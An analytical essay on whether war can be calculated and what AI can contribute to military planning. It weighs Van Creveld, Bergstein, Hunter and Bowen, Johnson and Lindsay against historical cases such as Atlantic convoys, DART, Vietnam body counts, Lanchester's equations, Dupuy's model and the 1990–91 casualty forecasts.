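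### Van Creveld on certainty and the thinking opponent

The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld treated uncertainty as a problem of organization. In *Command in War* (1985), he describes the history of command, from antiquity to Vietnam, as an endless search for certainty about the enemy, the surroundings and one's own troops. Better communications never ended the search, because armies used them to attempt more complicated operations, which needed more information. More reports also take longer to digest and make the important ones harder to find.

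According to Van Creveld, an organization that has too little information for its task can either process more information, which usually means more channels and a larger headquarters, or arrange itself and the task so that it can act on less. He concluded from his cases that armies usually do better with the second approach. In practice, this means letting junior commanders decide as much as possible and giving them units that can fight on their own for a while.

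At the river, the brigade could run all six rafts from one control post, sending each to the longest queue. This makes the fullest use of the rafts as long as the radios work. Or it could give each of three battalions two rafts and a stretch of bank. Some rafts would then sit idle while vehicles wait elsewhere, but a battalion that loses contact could keep crossing. Software for the control post makes the centralized plan more attractive in training, when nobody is jamming the radios.

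Van Creveld's preference therefore reflects a concern about dependence more than an objection to computing. A battalion with planning software on its own laptop could depend on headquarters less than before. He saw danger in designing an operation that works only if information keeps flowing.

*Technology and War* (1989) contrasts the logic of technology with that of conflict. An engineer can repeat what worked, measure the result and improve it, because no opponent is trying to stop him. In war, a method may fail because it worked before and the enemy has learned from it. Efficiency can also become a weakness. If an optimizer finds the best crossing site, an enemy with the same map and a similar optimizer can find it too, and will put his reserve there.

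The strongest argument against calculation is that the enemy thinks, but this doesn't rule calculation out. Game theory was developed for opponents who think, and the brigade's random choice between a northern and a southern site holds up even against an enemy who knows the method. But a thinking enemy also looks for moves that nobody put in the model, and an army cannot list all of those in advance.

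Van Creveld wrote both books in the 1980s, and neither is about learned systems. Anyone who cites them against AI in planning is extending his argument and has to show that it still applies. His point about the thinking opponent clearly still applies, because a learned system relies on past patterns that an enemy can change on purpose.

### Bergstein's nine sources of uncertainty

Bergstein turned the general doubt into the hypothesis that mathematics cannot be used to calculate the outcome of a war or the overall progress of the fighting. He included the word "overall" because analysts can calculate some things, such as how many missiles to fire at a single aircraft. At higher levels, he says, such procedures quickly become meaningless. He does not say at which level this happens, and a brigade's river crossing falls somewhere between firing at a single aircraft and fighting a whole war.

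In support, he lists nine sources of uncertainty, most of them from Clausewitz. Some arise because data is missing and others because there is nothing to measure, and a learned system can help much more with the first kind.

| Source of uncertainty | Kind | Would more data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime tests of a unit's cohesion are insufficient | Gap in data | Partly, but only combat is a full test |
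| Data from war soon lose their validity | Gap in data | Yes, if new data arrive faster than weapons and tactics change |
| It is sometimes unclear who has won | Gap in data | Yes, with better intelligence on the enemy's condition |
| Nobody can quantify the courage and talent of a whole force | No reliable measure | Little |
| Nobody can predict how popular passions will affect the war | No reliable measure | Little, since polls record a mood but not its breaking point |
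| Staffs can estimate relative strength but not calculate it | No reliable measure | Partly, for equipment and positions but not for will |
| Political influence has unpredictable effects | Adversary or politics | Little |
| Even broad guidelines for fighting can fail | Adversary or politics | Partly, for example through tests of captured weapons |
| Small accidents can cause disasters | Fits none of the three well | Partly, for faults that recur |

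More data would help a good deal with two of the nine and somewhat with four others. Bergstein's own account of the Battle of Midway in 1942 shows how much data can matter. The American fleet was weaker on paper, but American codebreakers had given its admiral an accurate picture of Japanese plans. But the American government could not have learned from any survey in 1965 when its public would turn against the war in Vietnam.

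Bergstein is right that war cannot be calculated if "calculate" means producing a single certain forecast, but hardly anyone claims to do that. His nine sources don't show that planners can't estimate probabilities well enough to choose between plans. Weather forecasters face chaotic air, incomplete measurements and small causes with large effects, yet they give useful odds of rain a few days ahead. Unlike war planners, though, they can check their forecasts every day and don't face an opponent who may react to what they predict.

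Bergstein admits that he knows too little mathematics to say whether a model could combine all nine sources. As a last resort, he asks why nobody has found a "durable" mathematical model for trading stocks, which should be easier. The example partly weakens his argument, because by 2003 Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, had been making large profits from mathematical models for years. Trading firms keep replacing their models because rivals copy them and markets change. A model can therefore be useful for a while without being durable, provided its users notice when it stops working.

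His advice to planners is more favorable to calculation than his title. He calls it stupid to plan only for the enemy's most probable intention, since the enemy will try to deceive. A defender should choose the option that best counters all the enemy's possible intentions, and an attacker can reason the same way. In the worst case, a crossing at the northern site succeeds 30% of the time and one at the southern site 40%, so a brigade that has to settle on one site would choose the southern one. Software can make this comparison for hundreds of plans without forecasting what the enemy will do, but it needs a list of the enemy's possible moves and a fair estimate of how each would affect each plan.

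Bergstein also borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who distinguished scientific prediction from prophecies about the course of history and wanted social science to test limited hypotheses one at a time. If armies followed Popper, they would stop trying to forecast wars and test narrower claims, for example, that a piece of software finds the implied tasks in an order.

### Models as tools for planners

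*Mathematics and War*, the volume that contains Bergstein's chapter, also contains one with the opposite title, Svend Clausen's *Warfare Can Be Calculated* (2003). Clausen, of the Danish Defence Research Establishment, works through the mathematical models that analysts use to compute the results of combat. He thinks combat modeling can hardly count as a science and sees it as a practical tool that supports military decision-makers. The two Danes contradict each other much less than their titles suggest, because Bergstein denies that anyone can calculate a war, while Clausen defends calculating combat.

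Clausen also warns that analysts have traditionally used deterministic models, which return a single result, and often give too little attention to the assumptions. The result can then differ from the true average, which is what users usually want. In the river crossing, suppose the rafts are equally likely to carry 60 or 40 vehicles an hour. A staff that uses the average rate of 50 will calculate a crossing time of 18 hours for 900 vehicles. But the two possible times are 15 hours and 22.5 hours, which average 18.75. The staff's estimate is 45 minutes too low and, worse, leaves out the even chance that the crossing will last until the following day.

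Clausen says that models that include chance avoid this error in principle but often become very complex. A staff must then choose between a simple model with a known flaw and a better one that few officers can inspect. For many planning questions, the simple model is good enough if someone runs it for both rates.

Bergstein expected calculation to stop being useful at the higher levels of war. Kathleen McKendrick takes nearly the opposite view in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Operations Planning*, a 2017 NATO paper, arguing that AI has the largest potential at those levels. Both could be right. A theater headquarters receives far more information than its officers can read, so help with it is very useful. But the headquarters makes few decisions of any one kind and waits months to see their results, so it will struggle to find out whether the help was any good. A staff deciding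 whether to trust a system needs evidence that it is reliable, not just that it has potential.

An article in War on the Rocks, an American defense magazine, goes further and argues that advanced AI should shape higher-level command decisions. It considers commanders who have to carry out a strategy that may be brilliant but that they cannot understand. People can come to trust a Go program's strange-looking moves because it has won thousands of games with them. A strategy program has no such record in real wars, and a commander who cannot understand its plan cannot tell whether the plan is brilliant or wrong. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, is more cautious. He accepts that AI can support and even imitate parts of operational planning, but warns against relying on it uncritically.

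### Hunter and Bowen on abduction

Newer critics of AI in command try to explain why machines in particular should fail, which the old argument did not do. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that machine learning relies on induction, which generalizes from past cases. Command in war requires abduction, which starts from a puzzling observation and proposes the explanation that would best account for it. They hold that neither form of logic can replace the other, so more data or computing power will not make AI fit to command at either the tactical or the strategic level.

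Suppose the enemy's guns across the river fall silent. In the brigade's records, silent guns have usually meant that the battery was moving. An officer notices that the enemy's radios have also gone quiet and their patrols have pulled back from one stretch of bank. She suspects that they want the brigade to cross there and are saving their ammunition for it. The records contain no such case. She has invented an explanation, which she can send a patrol to test.

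Hunter and Bowen are right that counting past cases would not produce her idea, but how a system was trained does not settle what it can do afterwards. A language model trained to predict text can list several explanations for silent guns, including a trap. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which a language model raised the possibility that its rival might mistake an accidental escalation for a deliberate one. Such answers don't prove that a model finds the right explanation when it matters, but they make it hard to maintain that a learned system cannot propose explanations at all. It would be more useful to know how often a model proposes the true explanation in situations unlike its training data, which exercise planners could measure by hiding a cause and scoring the model's guesses.

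Hunter and Bowen say the biggest hurdle for AI is undecidability, the existence of problems that no algorithm can solve in every case. They cite a proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues (2019) about the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Players can arrange its cards so that the forced moves carry out any computation, which means no program can always work out who will win. War is at least as open-ended as a card game. But the theorem gives people no advantage over machines, because people have no method that always works out the winner either. They still play *Magic* by judging positions well enough to win more often than not, and a program can try to do the same.

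Another of their examples is stronger. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with an encirclement tactic that a strong human player would have spotted. The program had been better than any human at ordinary Go, and its record gave no sign of the gap. The match illustrates Van Creveld's point about a thinking opponent, applied to a learned system. However, another program had found the weakness by playing against the Go program many times. Armies can use the same method to look for such gaps in their own systems before an enemy does.

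### Johnson on orientation

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) builds on the work of John Boyd, an American Air Force officer who described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson argues that orientation is the center of Boyd's idea, and that enthusiasts for military AI, who often use the loop to claim that the faster side wins, have left it out. Orientation is the picture of the world that a person brings to events, formed by culture, upbringing, experience and new information. It affects what people notice as well as what they decide. A machine that speeds up observation therefore gives commanders more to look at without helping them understand it.

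Johnson adds that effects in war are often out of proportion to their causes, and that force and politics feed back on each other. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one failure passes quickly to the next part. Johnson counts machine-learning algorithms among these systems, so people have little time to step in when something goes wrong.

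Johnson concludes that AI cannot reliably complement humans in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. The evidence for this broad claim is thin. He reports that critics of Boyd's loop find it vague and short of empirical support, and he defends it as a helpful analogy. An analogy can help engineers notice something they have overlooked, but it cannot establish what machines are unable to do. Johnson also grants that automation generally helps where information is good and judgments are predictable, which covers a large part of a brigade's staff work. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, also starts from Boyd but concludes, more practically, that armies should design teams in which people and machines fit together and adapt.

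Goldfarb and Lindsay's classification of tasks depends on keeping prediction and judgment separate. Johnson expects the two to blur in use, which is his most useful point for planners. Suppose the software at the river puts the chance of a counterattack within four hours at 20% and colors the site green on the commander's map. A developer decided that 20% counts as green, and the commander may never learn that someone else chose how much risk was acceptable. Showing him the number and letting him set the threshold would fix this case, but a large system contains hundreds of such choices, and nobody will review them all during an operation.

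For the same reason, Johnson doubts that armies can contain the effects of AI by allowing it only at the tactical level. A company commander who acts on a bad recommendation near a border can cause a crisis between governments.

### Lindsay on the institutions that AI needs

Clausewitz compared war to business competition, which he also saw as a conflict of human interests. AI has been very successful in business, but Jon Lindsay, Goldfarb's co-author, attributes that success to conditions that war lacks in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). Companies have plentiful data and many chances to train their systems, and they work under laws that others mostly obey. War is rare, full of confusion and fought without a common authority. A system's record in business is therefore a poor guide to how it will do in combat.

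Lindsay revives an objection from the 1980s, when the American government wanted an automated defense against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project and published his reasons. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that no one could test the system under realistic conditions. He also argued that military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and recalled programmers who were flown by helicopter to Navy ships. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time for such repairs.

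Parnas was writing about software with hand-written rules, but his conditions still separate planning tasks quite well. Software that schedules rafts meets all of them, because engineers know what the rafts can do, the brigade can try out the software in an exercise, and programmers can correct it afterwards. Software that forecasts what the enemy's reserve will do fails to meet two of them, because the enemy can change his habits and no exercise can reproduce his behavior. But planning leaves more time for correction than missile defense does, and a staff officer can overrule a forecast that looks wrong.

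Lindsay expects that armies wanting AI will create the missing conditions themselves by adding standard procedures, data management and specialists. He also expects them to use AI mainly where those conditions already exist. He says technologists tend to think of AI as a substitute for people and forget that it also creates work, as the car created a need for roads and repair shops. A headquarters could therefore need a larger staff to supply the software with data and check it. Van Creveld had described the same consequence of trying to process more information.

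Lindsay's argument is about institutions rather than what a given model can do, so better models would not refute it. This makes it more durable than the claims about logic or orientation. It would weaken if developers found a good replacement for combat data, such as simulations that carry over to real operations.

### Command intuition and its erosion

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, are concerned more with how machine advice affects officers over time than with whether the advice is good. They read Clausewitz as saying that a commander's *coup d'œil* is partly innate but grows through education, experience and repeated practice in making up one's own mind. An officer who has always had a recommendation from a machine gets less of that practice.

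They name three ways AI damages command. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. They cite research in which operators accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. The second is that many headquarters will use similar models and so overlook the same things. Third, they fear, as Johnson does in similar terms, that political and ethical choices will be hidden in the software's design, where no one answers for them.

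Headquarters that share a model are more likely to make the same mistake at once. Suppose three headquarters each have a 20% chance of missing an enemy deception. If they err independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all rely on the same model, they may miss it together, and the chance rises toward 20%. Testing one headquarters would not reveal the problem, because its own chance of missing the deception is still 20%.

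The claim about lost intuition is harder to judge, because the figure of 60 to 80% concerns single decisions, while judgment would erode over a career. To demonstrate that erosion, researchers would have to follow one group of officers who trained with software and another who trained without it, then compare how both groups plan when the software is switched off.

A related worry is that planning aids make officers work by the book. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment at Fort Leavenworth in which one team of eight Army officers planned by hand and another used software. The experimenters found no evidence that the software had this effect. But a comparison of two teams could detect only a very large effect, and it could not show what years of use would do.

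Gerras and Hill (2025), writing for the U.S. Army War College, argue that military AI will soon surpass even the most experienced commanders and that the era of human intuition is ending. If they are right, losing *coup d'œil* might matter no more than losing mental arithmetic did after pocket calculators. But a calculator's answers are easy to check. Commanders also have too few cases to learn from to become experts at contested river crossings, and a system meant to outperform them would face the same shortage. Headquarters would also still need people who can plan when the network is down.

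Software may also build judgment. Chess players train against programs much stronger than any human, and many learn faster as a result. How much an officer learns probably depends largely on whether she writes her own plan before she sees the machine's. If she does, she gets practice and feedback, and if she edits the machine's draft instead, she gets less of both. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat similarly propose that officers record the reasoning behind their decisions, routinely argue against the machine's recommendation, and keep a way of working without it.

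### The comparison with human planners

Nearly all these objections compare AI with what war demands, but an army deciding whether to adopt a system has to compare it with its current staff. Meerveld and colleagues make this case in *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023). They argue that the ethical debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and the risks of using AI, when it should look at every step of the military decision-making process and consider the weaknesses of people as well as machines. People also die when a tired staff overlooks a minefield, though nobody attributes those deaths to the lack of AI.

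The same reasoning can be used to justify buying any system. *Imaginaries of omniscience* criticizes the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for taking an arms race with China for granted in 2021 and for treating the known limits of AI as reasons to invest more. If limits are reasons to invest more, no test result can count against a system. The disadvantage of not using AI is a good argument for using it only in tasks where somebody has measured what staffs achieve without it.

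Human planners also fail because war is unpredictable, so its unpredictability is as much a reason to distrust generals with planning as to distrust software. Several of Bergstein's cases show such failures, although he uses them to make a different point. Stalin failed to foresee the German invasion of 1941 and forbade his generals to prepare for it. At Midway, the Japanese admiral spread out his ships based on a wrong estimate of what the Americans would do. Neither man was relying on a computer.

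Generals have some advantages that this comparison leaves out. A commander can notice that the aim no longer makes sense and ask for a new one, and he can answer for his decision before a court or a parliament. These are reasons to keep him in charge, but they don't show that he plans better without software.

Researchers cannot tell from the results of whole campaigns whether a decision-support system helps. Suppose brigades succeed in 60% of their river crossings without the system and 65% with it, an improvement well worth having. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe nearly 1,500 crossings with the system and as many without it. No army will fight that many. But an army can give the same hundred orders to staffs with and without the software and count the tasks each group misses.

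## What past wars show about calculation

Armies fight too few campaigns for anyone to test calculation on whole wars, but some tasks within past wars were repeated many times. During the Second World War, merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoy hundreds of times, and analysts could count how many arrived. Other tasks, such as forecasting the losses in a coming war, have left only a handful of cases, which are much harder to learn from.

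### Depth charges and convoys

In operational research, scientists study records of military operations to find better ways to use existing weapons and units. British scientists began this work in the 1930s while fitting radar into the country's air defenses. By 1942 all three British services had formal research groups, according to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*. The physicist Patrick Blackett set up one of the earlier teams in 1941 at Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted German submarines.

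Aircrews at the time set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down. A charge had a lethal radius of about 20 feet, so it could destroy only submarines between 80 and 120 feet deep. Blackett's team went through reports of air attacks and found that many submarines were still at or near the surface when the charges fell. The team recommended a setting of about 25 feet, which covers depths from 5 to 45 feet. The arithmetic was simple once the team knew how deep the submarines were. The Naval Submarine League reports that aircraft immediately began to sink more submarines, but gives no figures. The team also studied aiming, the size of the charges and the spacing between them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new setting.

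The evidence on convoy size is better. Escort ships were scarce, and the navies had to choose between many small convoys and a few large ones. In *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, U.S. Navy analysts studied 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. They did not count ships that had fallen behind.

| Merchant ships in the convoy | Average number of escorts | Average number of ships sunk |
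|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A convoy lost about one ship whatever its size, so each ship in the largest group faced about a third of the danger of a ship in the smallest. The analysts had several explanations. They assumed that the distance at which a submarine notices a convoy grows with the cube root of the number of ships. A convoy of 64 ships is then detectable from four times as far away as a single ship, but it replaces 64 separate targets, so submarines make only one-sixteenth as many contacts. A torpedo could also pass through only three or four columns of ships, however many the convoy had. Escorts guard the edge of a convoy, which grows more slowly than its area, so three times as many ships need an edge only about 1.7 times as long. Blackett found the effect of size in the statistics before a colleague worked out this last reason,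 according to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League.

The analysts predicted from theory that submarines would sink convoyed ships at about a tenth of the rate for ships sailing alone. In American waters in early 1942, submarines sank 4% of convoyed ships a month and 20% of the others, a ratio of one fifth. The analysts suggested that the ratio was higher than predicted because each submarine that found a convoy had called in one more on average. The Germans hunted in packs because convoys were hard to find, and if every contact had drawn ten effective submarines, convoys would have lost their advantage. An enemy who adapted could weaken the result, but the Allies would have seen the change in their monthly losses.

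Convoys also slowed deliveries, because ships had to wait in port for others and then sail more slowly. In June 1943, convoyed ships in the American coastal trade carried only 69% of the cargo they could have carried by sailing alone. The analysts combined this figure with the two loss rates and found that ships sailing alone would deliver more cargo in total for the first six or seven months, and that convoys would deliver more after that. The right choice therefore depended partly on how long the war would last, which nobody could learn from shipping records. The analysts leaned toward convoys as the more cautious choice, because going without them in a long war would do more harm than using them in a short one.

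### DART and the deployment to the Gulf

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American staffs had to plan how to move a large army to Saudi Arabia. They kept such plans in databases that listed what had to move, from where, to where and by when. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) says that creating or changing one of these databases often took longer than the crisis it was meant for.

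DART had begun as a testbed for planning research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That autumn its developers turned it into a working tool for U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world. A planner gave DART the movement database, the capacities of available ships and aircraft, and the limits of the ports. DART then simulated the deployment and graphed when forces would arrive and how busy each port would be. For example, if a plan sends 60 shiploads in 20 days through a port that can unload two ships a day, such a simulation shows that the cargo will need 30 days. The planner can then add a second port and rerun the simulation.

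Berliner and colleagues report that, with DART, the time between running a model and changing the plan fell from days to minutes. This is the developer's own account, but it is plausible because planners had been using slow shared computers with awkward software. DART's main functions were not new. Much of the gain came from modern workstations, a better database and a graphical display, so DART is better evidence for the value of faster calculation than for the value of AI.

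Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, made the well-known claim that DART repaid all 30 years of the agency's investment in AI within a few months (Hedberg, 2002). Checking this would require knowing what the deployment would have cost without DART, and nobody ran the same deployment with the older systems.

Transport planning suited calculation unusually well because planners knew what their ships could carry and Iraq barely interfered with the ships or ports. The simulation also didn't have to determine whether the army was sending the right forces, which was for commanders to decide. Berliner and colleagues expected analysis to become limited mainly by planners' ability to use the new tools, and thought easier access to the data might create a need for more accurate data.

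### What the Americans counted in Vietnam

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, brought quantitative management from the Ford Motor Company to the Pentagon. Captured ground meant little in Vietnam, so the number of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress. Gallitelli writes that units exaggerated this body count to please their superiors, and that it could not measure how determined the Viet Cong were. He cites *The War Managers* by General Douglas Kinnard, who found that only 2% of American commanders considered body counts an effective measure of success.

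An inflated count of enemy dead can reverse the conclusion a staff draws from it. Suppose an enemy can replace 100,000 soldiers a year and actually loses 80,000, so its army grows by 20,000. If units report 120,000 enemy dead, the staff will conclude that the army is shrinking by 20,000. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the error is in the reports. Even with an accurate count, the Americans would not have known how many losses the other side was willing to accept.

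The Americans introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to measure who controlled the countryside, which was closer to the aim of the war. Every month, American advisers graded thousands of hamlets on indicators of security and development, and a computer compiled the grades. The advisers were partly grading the success of their own work, and many depended on interpreters and local officials for information. A quiet hamlet was also hard to interpret, because it could be controlled by the government or by guerrillas who had no reason to fight there. In 1970 the Americans changed the method so that advisers answered more specific questions and a computer worked out the grades. This made the grades more consistent, but it could not correct answers that were wrong in the same way everywhere.

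Van Creveld saw Vietnam as a case of too much information, but the convoy analysts also collected a great many numbers. They had the advantage of counting sunk ships, the loss they wanted to prevent, and people at the port would notice if a ship failed to arrive. In Vietnam, nobody independent checked most body counts, and enemy deaths mattered only if they brought the war closer to an end.

### Lanchester's equations

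A combat model calculates the course of a battle from the strengths of the two sides. Frederick Lanchester, a British car maker and engineer, published some of the best-known equations for this around the time of the First World War. Let x and y be the numbers of fighters on two sides. Let a be the rate at which one fighter on side X puts opponents out of action, and b the same rate for side Y. If all fighters can see and aim at an opponent, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

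dx/dt = −b·y  and  dy/dt = −a·x.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives a·x dx = b·y dy. Integrating from the starting numbers x₀ and y₀ gives

a(x₀² − x²) = b(y₀² − y²).

The difference a·x² − b·y² therefore stays the same throughout the battle. Under this square law, side X wins if the difference is positive and side Y wins if it is negative. Watkins, in *Lanchester's Theory of Warfare*, repeats Lanchester's illustration, in which one machine gunner is as effective as 16 riflemen. Replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine gunners, not 63, because a side's strength is proportional to its effectiveness but to the square of its numbers.

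Suppose 1,000 fighters fight 800 equally effective opponents until one side has nobody left. The larger side wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors. If each fighter on the smaller side is 1.5 times as effective, the larger side still wins, but with √(1,000² − 1.5 × 800²) = 200 survivors. If each is 1.6 times as effective, the smaller side wins with √(1.6 × 800² − 1,000²)/√1.6, or about 122 survivors.

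The predicted winner changes when the smaller side is 1.5625 times as effective as the larger. No staff can estimate the relative quality of two armies that precisely before they fight, so nobody can use the model to predict the winner when the true value may be near 1.5. The model can still be useful when less precision is needed. If the staff is confident that the smaller side is at most 1.3 times as effective, the model predicts a comfortable victory for the larger side, with at least 410 survivors.

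That conclusion also depends on using the right equations. When soldiers fire into an area without seeing individual targets, a crowded enemy loses more people than a thinly spread one. Each side's losses are then proportional to the product of the two forces' sizes, and a force's strength is proportional to its size rather than to the square of its size. If both forces occupy areas of the same size and their fighters are equally effective, 1,000 fighters beat 800, but only 200 of them survive. If the smaller side's fighters are 1.5 times as effective, that side wins with about 133 survivors, although under the square law the larger side would win. A staff would have to know how the battle will be fought before choosing between the two laws.

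Lanchester's equations always give the same result for the same inputs, but a stochastic model picks each casualty at random. In the battle where the smaller side is 1.5 times as effective, its 800 fighters start with the firepower of 1,200, against 1,000 on the other side, so the first casualty has a 1,200/2,200, or 55%, chance of being on the larger side. The model draws a casualty, updates the numbers and repeats until one side is gone. Over many runs, the larger side wins only about three times in four. Even these odds overstate how predictable the battle is, because the model treats 1.5 as exact and draws each casualty independently, while in a real battle one bad order can endanger a whole unit.

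### Dupuy's model and its tests

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, built his model from records of past battles. His formula for a side's combat power, as Gallitelli gives it, is

P = S × V × CEV.

S is the strength of the force, which Dupuy calculated by scoring its weapons. V covers conditions such as terrain and defensive positions. CEV, the combat effectiveness value, represents the quality of the troops, including their leadership, training and morale.

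Nobody can observe CEV directly, so Dupuy derived it from battles by comparing the actual result with the one expected from the other factors. If two forces look equal in S and V but one does 20% better, its CEV is 1.2. An analyst can fit the formula to almost any single past battle this way, so the test is whether a CEV found in some battles predicts the results of others.

Dupuy had validated the first version of the model mainly on division-level battles from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Lawrence (1996) pointed out in *Validating A Combat Model (Part II)* that only 16 of the original engagements had fewer than 5,000 people on one side. Most of the original engagements lasted one to three days, and the Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, advises less confidence in results for shorter or longer battles. In 1996 the institute tested the later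 version on 76 battalion-level engagements (The Dupuy Institute, *TDI Friday Read*, 2019).

The model's results were mixed. Lawrence (1997) discusses 12 problem cases from the First World War in *Validating A Combat Model (Part VI)*. *Validating A Combat Model (Part VII)* adds eight from the Second World War, and *Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)* adds eight from later wars. These 28 cases make up more than a third of the engagements. At Tu-Vu in Indochina, the model predicted that the defenders would win and the attackers would lose 208 people, but the attacking Viet Minh took the position and lost 1,200. To judge the overall score fairly, we would also need to know how often a much simpler rule, such as betting on the larger force, picks the winner.

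The historical data caused another dispute. Dupuy had concluded that German ground forces in Italy were better, soldier for soldier, than the British and Americans. Niklas Zetterling checked German archives for *CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943* (1997) and found that Dupuy's database overstated German artillery in the autumn of 1943 by about 100%. With fewer guns, the Germans must have fought even better than Dupuy thought to get the same results. Lawrence largely accepted the correction but pointed out a second error, which happens to partly offset the first. The Germans did not report lightly wounded men who soon returned to duty, so their losses looked about 17 to 20% too low in comparisons with Allied losses.

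Later modelers also borrowed parts of Dupuy's work without the rest. James Taylor (1997), in *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces*, warned that important Pentagon models used Dupuy's curves for casualties and rates of advance but calculated force ratios with different weapon scores, so the ratios were not on the scale the curves assumed. Taylor thought Dupuy's approach was scientifically sound, but only if it was used as a whole. The same caution applies to planning software that feeds a loss rate from one model into another.

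### Biddle on force ratios

In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle tested simpler predictors and found that several common measures of material superiority, such as the size of the armed forces, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. He argued that the way armies use their forces matters more. Troops who spread out, use cover and coordinate their movement with fire can survive modern weapons, while those who don't may lose heavily even if they outnumber the enemy. In Lanchester's terms, the effectiveness of each side's troops (a and b) differs so much between armies that their numbers (x and y) alone are a poor guide to who will win.

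Numbers still matter. A government that expects to be crushed will often give in without fighting, so a list of wars leaves out many cases in which numbers would have predicted the result. For individual battles, as opposed to whole wars, Gallitelli cites a study by Lawrence of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 that supports using force ratios to estimate outcomes, together with factors such as morale, training and surprise. A brigade planning a river crossing therefore has little reason to trust software that ranks courses of action by force ratio alone.

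### The casualty forecasts of 1990–91

Several analysts published forecasts of American losses before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which makes the war a rare test of predictions that nobody could adjust afterwards. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects most of them. Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020) adds forecasts by Dupuy and by the U.S. Third Army, which planned the Army's part of the operation.

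| Forecaster | Basis | American losses, killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Third Army planners | Army doctrine and planning methods | Up to 20,000 in the first five days |
| Central Command medical staff | Not known | 20,000, including 7,000 killed |
| Barry Posen | Loss rates from 1944, 1967 and 1973 | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein | Combat model | 3,000 to 16,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy | Combat model | 3,337 |
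| John Mearsheimer | Qualitative comparison of the armies | Fewer than 1,000 killed |

American forces lost 148 killed and 467 wounded in action, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). Anderson gives lower figures, 102 and 417, which would not change the ranking of the forecasts. Third Army's forecast for five days was more than 30 times the actual losses for the whole war, and Dupuy's was more than five times the actual losses. Those losses fell below even the lowest of Dupuy's ranges, though each allowed for an error of 50% either way.

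Anderson concludes that a quantitative method based on historical data would have served Third Army better. His comparison supports this for one war and one rival method, but Mearsheimer did at least as well without a combat model. Third Army's planners also used quantitative methods, so using numbers was not enough to make a forecast good. Mearsheimer's advantage was judging the difference in quality between the two armies fairly well.

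Some of Dupuy's error came from his inputs. He assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops against 435,000 on the coalition side. According to the Dupuy Institute, a later U.S. Air Force survey put the Iraqis at only 336,000 in January 1991, and bombing and desertion cut that to between 200,000 and 220,000 before the ground attack. The coalition had about 540,000, so it outnumbered the Iraqis by roughly 2.5 to 1. If Lanchester's square law had applied, correcting the troop numbers alone would have changed the ratio of fighting strengths by a factor of about eight. Dupuy also underestimated the effects of the bombing and the coalition's superior quality. Morale is hard to include in such calculations, and *The Perfect Enemy* notes that even well-known accounts written after the war barely discussed Iraqi morale.

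A forecast can also change the plan it describes. Early official estimates of 20,000 to 30,000 casualties probably assumed a frontal attack with a single Army corps. President Bush then approved a larger force and a move around the Iraqi flank, partly out of concern about casualties. Comparing the early estimates with the final losses is unfair because the Army never carried out the original plan. But the December and February estimates were still around 20,000 after the plan had changed, so this objection does not apply to them.

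Staffs may have good reasons to plan for more casualties than they expect. Suppose each missing hospital bed does nine times as much harm as each empty one. The staff should then prepare enough beds to have a 90% chance of meeting the need, which will usually be too many. But extra medical support takes transport from other units, and Anderson argues that the high estimates led the Army to put medical support ahead of combat power. A commander who receives only the number of beds cannot tell how much of it is a forecast and how much is a safety margin.

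The forecasts could still have helped a president decide whether to fight, although a medical planner could not have used them to order beds. Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam*, points out that independent scholars' forecasts were generally closer than the Pentagon's. Nearly all of these scholars correctly expected a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam.

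### Selection and hindsight

People remember DART and the depth-charge study because they were successes. Few historians write about an analysis that nobody used or that made no difference, so we can't estimate from the known cases how often calculation succeeds in war. But a single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The convoy study shows that calculation can be useful against an enemy who adapts, and Vietnam shows that more measurement doesn't always improve control.

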